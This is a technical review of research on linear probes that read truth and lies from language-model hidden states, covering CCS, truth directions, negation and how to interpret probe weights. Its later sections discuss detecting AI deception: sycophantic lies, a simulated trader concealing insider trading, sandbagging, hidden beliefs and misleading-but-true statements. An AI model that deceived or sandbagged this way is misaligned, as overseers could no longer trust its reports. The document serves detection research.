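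It is odd that a linear probe can find the word this way, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A direction that recorded only "Banana" would give both texts the same probability, and its loss would be high. The hidden states must also encode the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer, like the exclusive-or that gives the colour of an Othello disc.

In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They admit that the probe may just detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than track her opinion.

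In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong answer when a text is about a company. The individual questions had no special wording to mark them. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and K-means mostly matched the correct answers.

The distractions did not always work. On a topic-classification task, PCA and K-means still did well with "Banana" and "Shed" added. A version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions was also more resistant, and the methods picked up Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

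Burns had answered part of this objection a year earlier, in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise the argument, a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, doubted that there would be so few. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt it, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe should help a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs is consistent too.

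The proofs don't settle how many such features exist, which is an empirical question. But the experiments suggest that the loss is not the main reason CCS works. PCA, which ignores consistency, reached 70.1% in Burns and colleagues' tests, barely less than CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave the same answers. Pairing the texts and subtracting the averages apparently accounts for most of the methods' success, because it makes truth the largest remaining difference. When another difference is larger, the methods tend to find that instead, and a researcher without labels may not notice.

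### Pushing attention heads towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) again used labeled data, this time to test whether a truth direction could make a model more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-answer pairs.

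Li and colleagues probed the output of each attention head, before the model adds it to the residual stream, rather than the hidden state. They trained 1,024 linear probes on LLaMA-7B, one per head. Many did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, compared with about 56% for always answering "false". The researchers split the question-answer pairs at random, so some held-out answers probably belonged to questions that also appeared in the training set with a different answer.

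They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed their outputs while the model wrote:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output, θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along it, and α sets the strength. They repeated this for every token of the answer. They compared the probe's weights, the difference of means and a direction from CCS as choices for θ.

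On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness on the benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. It also improved scores on three other benchmarks, though by less. A fixed vector can't supply the answer to a particular question, so much of the information must already have been in the model.

Some of the gain could come from caution, though. Li and colleagues found that stronger shifts made answers more truthful but less helpful. A model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", so TruthfulQA's main score also counts whether an answer is informative. But a model shifted along a direction for scepticism about popular beliefs would still do well, because the questions target popular mistakes.

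### Simple statements and visible separation

Marks and Tegmark used plain statements of facts that the models had very likely learned, and avoided misleading questions. Each of their main data sets follows one template: a city is in a country, a Spanish word has an English meaning, or one number is larger or smaller than another. Other data sets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or".

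The datasets were designed to remove shortcuts. False statements about cities name each country about as often as true ones do, so an ending such as "China" doesn't help predict whether a statement is true. In the statements joined by "and", each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, so the whole statement is true half the time.

The most obvious alternative to a truth direction is a plausibility direction, since a model trained on text may just represent how probable a sentence is. For Llama-2-70B, truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish translations and 0.85 on the cities, but −0.89 and −0.63 on the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also built a data set of non-factual text that ends in either the most likely token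 or the hundredth most likely, to test how a probe trained only on plausibility performs.

Marks and Tegmark first had to decide which hidden states to probe. They gave Llama-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked it to label the third. Then they ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied single hidden states from that run into the original run, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. Three groups of states affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, including the full stop, and those where the model gives its answer. The second group looked most like a record of whether the whole statement was true, similar to the record of sentiment that Tigges and colleagues found at commas. Marks and Tegmark probed the hidden state at the full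 stop in layer 15.

Marks and Tegmark plotted these hidden states with PCA, which picks out the directions along which data vary most. In the two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements from the same data set formed visibly separate clusters. But they had designed the data so that little besides truth varied, so the plots don't show that truth would stand out in ordinary text.

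The clusters of true and false statements did not always line up from one data set to another. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, grouped statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

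The reversal makes sense if the hidden states encode more than one relevant feature. Suppose the first entry is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 if the first number named is the larger and −1 otherwise:

| Statements | True | False | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" | (1,1) | (−1,−1) | (2,2) |
| "smaller than" | (1,−1) | (−1,1) | (2,−2) |
| both together | average (1,0) | average (−1,0) | (2,0) |

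A probe trained on either set alone mixes truth with the order of the numbers. Training on both sets cancels the effect of order. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, the probes carried over better to other data sets. In both larger models, probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish translations, a transfer on which Garg's text-only classifier did no better than chance. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text also did well on the translations, but they did worse than chance on some data sets where true statements are less likely than false ones. The likelihood of the text alone therefore can't explain the results.

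Difference of means, logistic regression and CCS performed about equally well on the larger models. Marks and Tegmark claimed in an earlier version of their paper that difference of means generalises better, but in the later version they claim only that it does as well as the others.

### Changing which statements the model calls true

The methods differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used their directions to change the models' output. They had the models label statements about Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. When a statement was false, they added the truth direction to the middle group of hidden states, and when it was true, they subtracted it. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement raised the probe's score to that of the average true statement.

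To measure the effect, let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements the score is

(D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did real truths. The table gives the effect on false statements first and the effect on true statements second:

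| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
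| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means changed the output several times as much as logistic regression in most comparisons, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression sometimes had more effect. CCS, which was tested on the two data sets with opposites, also had less effect than the difference of means.

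Marks and Tegmark explain the gap in much the same way as the six-point example. They say that when the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another feature, logistic regression classifies better by picking a direction tilted away from the line between the class means.

In the last row, a difference of means from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more than the one from both kinds of number comparison did. The researchers suggest that this worked because the translations are the data set where truth and probability coincide most closely. If so, the experiment can't fully separate truth from probability on that model. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model are clearer, because the direction from likely and unlikely text had an effect of only 0.27 on true statements, while every difference of means from true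 and false statements reached at least 0.89.

Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the number probes more accurate on the translations but, for reasons that also remain unexplained, reduced the effect of the difference-of-means direction on the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

Together with the transfer results, these interventions are good evidence that the larger Llama-2 models encode the truth of simple factual statements in a linearly readable form, and that the directions affect which label the models give. The interventions all used prompts that called for a label, so they don't show how much the models rely on the directions in other contexts.

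Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish truth from being widely believed or easy to verify. "Paris is in France", for example, is both true and widely believed, so a direction for common belief would have passed the same tests. Telling the two apart would require false statements that most people believe, like the false answers collected in TruthfulQA.

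## How far does a truth probe carry over to new kinds of statement?

A probe that rates "The earth orbits the sun" as true should rate "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that classifiers built with Azaria and Mitchell's method often fail this test.

They trained the same kind of small neural network on hidden states from LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, and tested it on negated statements about science and companies, about half of them true. These are the accuracies at layer 56 of 60:

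| Topic | Plain statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

For the last column, the training data included the plain statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic. The classifiers still did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data, rather than truth itself. That feature was somewhat sensitive to negation, since a classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated science statements.

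### A direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They took statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and approximated the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 12 by

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the statement's data set, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

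The formula shows when a probe trained on plain statements will fail. Its difference of means points along t_G + t_P, whereas true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The gap it finds between them is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, can't separate the class averages if the two are equally long, and reverses their order if t_P is longer.

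t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fit, t_P had an AUROC near 1 for plain statements and near 0 for negated ones. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal another large direction. Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics.

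*Social Priors* (2026) refitted the general direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. The direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both plain and negated statements, and between 0.94 and 1.00 on other statements in 15 versions of the model.

Bürger and colleagues also tested a classifier based on t_G on role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. Although it was trained only on simple facts, it was 93.8% accurate on 104 clear lies and honest replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the prompt mentions the termites, so the classifier might succeed by detecting that the reply contradicts earlier text.

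### When the model takes "not" into account

How well a truth probe carries over to negated statements can depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for plain statements about cities were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

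The two directions change across layers as the formula would suggest. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth.

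For statements about cities, t_P has a simpler description. The product τ·p is 1 whenever the city is in the named country, whether the statement affirms or denies it. A model could compute early that Paris and France match, and only later combine this with the word "not".

Some models don't seem to complete that step even in later layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants, two thirds of the way through their layers. In two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on plain statements ordered negated ones backwards. Other probes separated the true negated statements from the false ones perfectly, so the information was available. Apertus's own answers were also backwards on average, while OLMo 2's were only weakly related to the truth. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the same statements perfectly, so the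 layer alone doesn't determine whether a model handles negation.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to check. One set had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." When the list had two cities, a probe trained on such statements was almost perfect, perhaps because the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. When it had three or more, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists.

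Probes could detect the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only at later layers than the truth of simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on these sums separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is good evidence for a shared direction, since the two sets have almost no wording in common. The same probe did much worse on expressions with two or three operations, and even a probe trained on expressions with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on those with three.

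These failures may come from the model's arithmetic rather than from its truth direction. If the model hasn't worked out the result by the final full stop, the hidden state there can't encode whether the statement is correct. Poulis and colleagues argue that this can't explain the failure on five-city lists, because a probe trained on such lists can detect whether they are true. But that probe's AUROC was only 0.82, and they didn't check whether the models themselves, the largest of which had about 9 billion parameters, could answer.

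Instructions also affected the probes. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then probed the last token. For simple facts, the resulting truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without instructions. Different wordings of the question gave directions similar to one another, and replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one found without instructions.

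So the change seems to depend on the cue to answer. After the cue, the model is about to produce a word such as "Yes" or "No", and the probe may partly detect that word. This could also explain why the arithmetic probes transferred better to simple facts with instructions, since the same few answers then fit every task.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty:

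| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" describes acceptable behaviour |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims and their false counterparts, except for the ethical ones, which came from an existing data set. Ying and colleagues presented each claim as a reply from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged the layer 33 hidden states over the reply, and fitted a logistic regression probe. Probes trained on any one kind of claim transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

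They then built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and Ying and colleagues count these switches as lies. In the honest comparison cases, the user favoured the answer the model had given without the biography.

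The other set puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement violates that expectation and counts as the lie. Ying and colleagues call this expectation-inverted lying.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. In the sycophancy set, the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest cases, so a probe that detects whether a reply fits its context would score about 0.5. The model may also have deferred to the expert instead of lying, in which case the labels are wrong.

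In the expectation-inverted set, the labels are the opposite of literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that perfectly tracked the user's expectation would score 1. The probes scored near 0.55, so they followed neither consistently. The reversed labels also help explain why a probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth sets.

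When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets, it did well on all of them. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist and that training on a single kind of statement fails to find them. But a direction that works on every set need not represent anything the sets share. For example, if true and false statements differ along (1,0) in one domain and along (0,1) in another, neither domain's probe works on the other, but the direction (1,1) works on both.

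The joint probe also can't be detecting literal truth in every case, because it has learned to classify true statements as lies when the user has asked for dishonesty. "Honest in this context" would better describe what its labels have in common.

### Do two probes point the same way?

The usual way to compare probe directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Ying and colleagues weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states in the test data:

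cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose two probes have the weights (1,3) and (1,−3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first entry of the hidden states has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, with no correlation between them, the cosine weighted by these variances is 0.998. The probes' weights differ only on the entry that hardly varies, so the probes sort the examples almost identically.

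The adjustment matters because the 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Azizian and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly at right angles, which is one argument for several notions of truth. Ying and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because they found ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of data sets, including some with excellent transfer.

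The R² of 0.98 explains less about transfer than it seems to. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the target data and separates it almost perfectly, so any probe with closely matching scores will also do well. Training that target probe also requires labels, which a researcher could use to measure transfer directly.

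### Deception probes and the choice of features

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) extended truth probes to situations where a model deceives to achieve a goal. Their scenarios include role-play, a simulated trader who may hide from a manager that a trade was based on inside information, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Ying and colleagues tested earlier probes, including one from this work trained on factual claims, and found that they also failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

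Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether such failures come from the hidden states or from the training. They trained probes on the role-play scenarios alone, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on the others. Then they took the top 100 PCA directions of the role-play hidden states and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer best. The subsets averaged between 8 and 15 directions. The AUROCs were:

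| Test scenario | All features | Best subset found with test labels | Subset chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The search used labels from the test scenarios to choose the directions, though not to set the probe's weights. For the last column, a language model judged how general the contrast seemed between examples with extreme values along each direction, without access to any test data. On another insider-trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

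The role-play data were enough to train a probe that transfers, but ordinary training put weight on features that work only in role-play. Only five directions appeared in the subsets for more than one test scenario, so Yoo and Skapars did not find one deception direction common to all the scenarios.

### One notion of truth or several?

The best evidence for a general truth direction is transfer to material outside the probe's training data. For simple facts, this evidence is fairly strong. Bürger and colleagues' direction worked on topics left out of the fit, and Poulis and colleagues' probe, trained on sums, worked on cities. A probe trained on too little variety can easily miss a general truth direction. According to Ying and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on one data set lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but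 training on more than 40 data sets gave robust transfer.

Truth probes carry over less well to sycophantic lies. A probe trained on four kinds of truth together, all except the ethical kind, had an AUROC of only 0.62 on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.74 in its base version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 0.59 in the chat version and 0.74 in the base version. Ying and colleagues suggest that training a model as an assistant separates sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, and that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two pairs of Qwen models, they found the gap between chat and base scores only when they penalized the probe's weights more strongly.

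Ying and colleagues think that general and specific truth directions coexist. Using the erasure method INLP, they removed directions that distinguished true from false statements across many domains, then found others that worked well in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. With another erasure method, LEACE, they found directions shared by some domains but not others. Some of the narrow directions may only reflect quirks of the data, since the researchers acknowledge that claims written by a language model can contain misleading cues.

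To test whether the directions affect the model's output, they steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model along them on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong one. Most domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio, by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease). These effects are small.

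Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture assembled by the probe, while the model uses only the specific directions. This would fit the example in which (1,1) works on both domains. But the test favoured the specific directions, because all the questions were factual and most of those directions came from factual data. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm.

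The evidence favours a shared direction for simple facts, though probes often recover it badly. Joint training gives good results on lies, but these could equally come from one notion of truth or from several that the probe has added together. A better test would be to train the probe on every kind of lie except one, then try it on the kind left out.

### Truth, common belief and what is expected

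Even perfect transfer to new kinds of statement can't show that a direction represents truth. It may represent common belief instead, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledged about their own data. Adding more data sets of the same kind can't separate the two.

Some successful transfers are evidence against the idea that probes detect literal truth. Probes trained on facts about the real world also rate sentences like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although the events they describe never happened. An informed speaker would accept both kinds of sentence in context. The ethical labels also reflect what people generally consider acceptable.

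von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a group that includes Bürger, built data sets in which truth and its usual companions come apart:

| Rival to truth | How they separated it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely |
| A character's belief | The prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 |
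| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, but only the wrong answer uses them |

Each of the eight earlier probes tested failed on at least one of these sets. Many also failed when the model played characters such as a flat-earther, especially when true and false replies both followed the same character prompt. A new linear probe, whose training data included simple facts with answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three tests and did best overall. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to distinguish truth from these alternatives, but the earlier training data did not require the probes to use it.

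von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions on which the model's usual answer was wrong. This makes sense for detecting lies, but it means that their main test can't distinguish what is true from what the model normally says.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of an earlier era believed was nearly at right angles to the truth probe, and presents this as evidence that the two properties are distinct. The evidence is weak if the angle was measured with the ordinary cosine, because probes for two kinds of truth can also be nearly at right angles by that measure and still transfer well.

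A lie detector needs to track what a model believes, which may differ from both the truth and common opinion. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read hidden states did much worse on these models than on models that had been prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

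In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would miss this kind of deception, because it flags only false statements.

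## Why does a probe's weight vector not explain itself?

Researchers can't tell what a probe detects just by checking which entries of the hidden state have large weights in its weight vector w, or by measuring the angle between w and the weights of other probes. A large weight can fall on an entry that has nothing to do with the property, and two probes with nearly identical scores can point in very different directions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore had to build special data sets to find out what eight truth probes were detecting.

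### Weights are filters

In the six-point example, the second entry takes the same values in both classes, yet the direction that separates them, (1,−1), gives it as much weight as the first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use almost the same example to warn brain researchers about weights. One sensor records a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, and another records only the heartbeat:

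x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the signal s, so the best weights are (1,−1). A researcher who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon reading the weights this way to decide where to cut.

The six points have exactly this form. The second entry is d, which takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and s is 2 for the positives and 0 for the negatives.

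An entry that is uninformative by itself can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5,0) and (−1.5,0), and within each class the second entry tends to fall when the first rises. The best weights are proportional to (1,2). The second entry by itself has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, but combining it with the first raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

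Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it has to pick up the signal and also cancel whatever else varies. They contrast it with a pattern, a vector a that describes how the hidden state changes when the probe's score changes. To find the pattern, let μ be the average hidden state, let s = w·(h − μ) be the score, and write

h = μ + s·a + ε

where ε is the part of the hidden state that is uncorrelated with the score. Subtracting μ, multiplying both sides by s and averaging removes ε. The left side becomes Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the hidden states, both classes together, and the right side becomes Var(s)·a. So

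a = Σw / Var(s)

For the six points, the entries have variances of 10/6 and 4/6 and a covariance of 4/6, which gives

Σw = (10/6 − 4/6, 4/6 − 4/6) = (1, 0)

The scores have a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1,0). Its second entry is zero, and it points in the same direction as the difference of means, (2,0).

For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern always points along the difference of the class means. The weights are w = S⁻¹δ, where S is the covariance within the classes and δ is the difference of means. The overall covariance Σ is S plus a multiple of δδᵀ, so the pattern Σw is a multiple of δ. The correction therefore only gives a direction that a researcher could have found by subtracting the two means. It is more informative for logistic regression, whose pattern can differ from the difference of means.

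Filters are suited to reading a property, and patterns to changing it. LEACE, for example, measures along a filter and corrects along a pattern.

### The same model in other coordinates

Suppose someone multiplied the second entry of every hidden state by ten, and changed the next layer's weights to divide it by ten again. The next layer would compute the same thing as before, but a probe would need different weights. In general, if h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, then w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Every score stays the same, because

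((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

Here is what happens to two probes for the six points:

| | Original coordinates | Second entry times ten |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | (3,1) | (3,10) |
| Probe P | (1,−1) | (1,−0.1) |
| P's score | 2 | 2 |
| Probe Q | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Q's score | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary cosine of P and Q | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The probes are 45 degrees apart by the ordinary cosine in one set of coordinates and almost identical in the other. The covariance-weighted cosine, which Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer, is the same in both because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

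The effect of steering with a probe's weights also depends on the coordinates. Adding P's weights to (3,1) gives (4,0). In the stretched coordinates, P's weights are (1,-0.1), and adding them to (3,10) gives (4,9.9), which is (4,0.99) in the original coordinates. A difference of means doesn't have this problem, since it stretches along with the hidden states.

Even the choice of w can depend on the coordinates. P's second weight adds 1 to a penalty on squared weights in the original coordinates but only 0.01 in the stretched ones, so penalised logistic regression may produce a different classifier.

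A real transformer doesn't allow quite this much freedom in its middle layers. In models like Llama, a rescaling step divides each hidden state by roughly its length, and stretching one entry changes that length. Rotating all the hidden states keeps their lengths the same, so a model with rotated hidden states and suitably adjusted weights gives the same output. Rotations also leave the ordinary cosine unchanged, which partly justifies using it. But they change the individual entries of w, so there is little point in asking what the weight on entry 1,000 means.

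Training does seem to favour some axes, though, and Gurnee and colleagues allow for such "optimization quirks". In trained transformers, a few entries of the hidden state are often much larger than the rest, which would be unlikely if every axis were equivalent. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so its result depends on the axes. Still, an unusually large entry does not necessarily have a meaning of its own.

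### What the model's predictions determine

A model's output probabilities depend only on the products λ(x)·γ(y) of final hidden states and word vectors. For any invertible matrix A, replacing λ with Aλ and γ with (A⁻¹)ᵀγ changes the coordinates but leaves every probability the same.

Roeder and colleagues proved a converse in 2021. Suppose two models have final hidden states of the same size and always give the same probabilities. If one model's hidden states and the differences between its word vectors each span every dimension, the two models can differ only by such a matrix A. In *All or None* (2025), Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues extend this result to models that leave some dimensions unused or have hidden states of different sizes. In that case, the matrix relates only the parts of the hidden states that affect the probabilities, and the other parts can differ in any way.

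Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share. Their version of linear probing takes a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", and requires a probe on the hidden state after a text to reproduce the probabilities that the model would give "yes" and "no" if the question followed the text. They show that if one model meets a somewhat stronger linear condition for a question, every model with the same predictions meets it too and can be probed in this way. This result requires that the condition concern only the parts of the hidden state that affect the probabilities.

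So a probe's success can follow from the model's predictions, but its weights also depend on the coordinates the model happened to learn. The theorem covers only the last layer and only models whose probabilities match exactly, which those of separately trained models never quite do.

Marconato and colleagues also point out that real models look more orderly than the theorem requires. Large distortions in the unused parts would dominate a PCA plot, yet plots like those of Marks and Tegmark show clear linear structure. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others, but they do not explain how.

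### An inner product for concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch looked for a way to measure angles that doesn't depend on arbitrary coordinates. Suppose the output layer had these vectors for two English words and their French translations:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0,0) |
| queen | (1,0) |
| roi | (1,1) |
| reine | (2,1) |

The gender difference is (1,0) and the language difference is (1,1). They are 45 degrees apart, although gender and language can vary independently. Adding (1,0) to the final hidden state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by (1,0)·(1,0) = 1. But it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by (1,1)·(1,0) = 1, so it makes French more likely too.

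A causal inner product is one under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Park and colleagues propose

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. For the four words, C⁻¹(1,0) = (4,−4), and the product of this vector with (1,1) is 0, so gender and language are now at right angles.

The same matrix gives the vector to add to the hidden state. Adding (1,−1), which is (4,−4) scaled down, raises "queen" relative to "king" by 1 and "reine" relative to "roi" by 1, and leaves "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. C⁻¹ therefore turns a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it, much as Σ turns a filter into a pattern.

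This inner product stays the same when the coordinates change, but it assumes that gender and language are uncorrelated in the vocabulary. That holds for the four words, which contain every combination of the two equally often. If most of the French words in a vocabulary were feminine, C would mix gender with language.

### Many weight vectors, almost the same scores

Even in fixed coordinates, the data may not determine w. Suppose hidden states vary along some direction u with a standard deviation of only ε. Adding c·u to w then changes the scores by a constant, which b can absorb, plus a variation of about cε.

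The probes (1,3) and (1,−3), whose weights differed only on an entry that hardly varied, were an example.

The training data may not vary along some directions. If there are 1,000 training examples with 4,096 entries each, their differences span at most 999 dimensions. That leaves at least 3,097 directions in which any weights would fit the training examples equally well, so the training method determines the weights there. A penalty on squared weights, for instance, sets them to zero.

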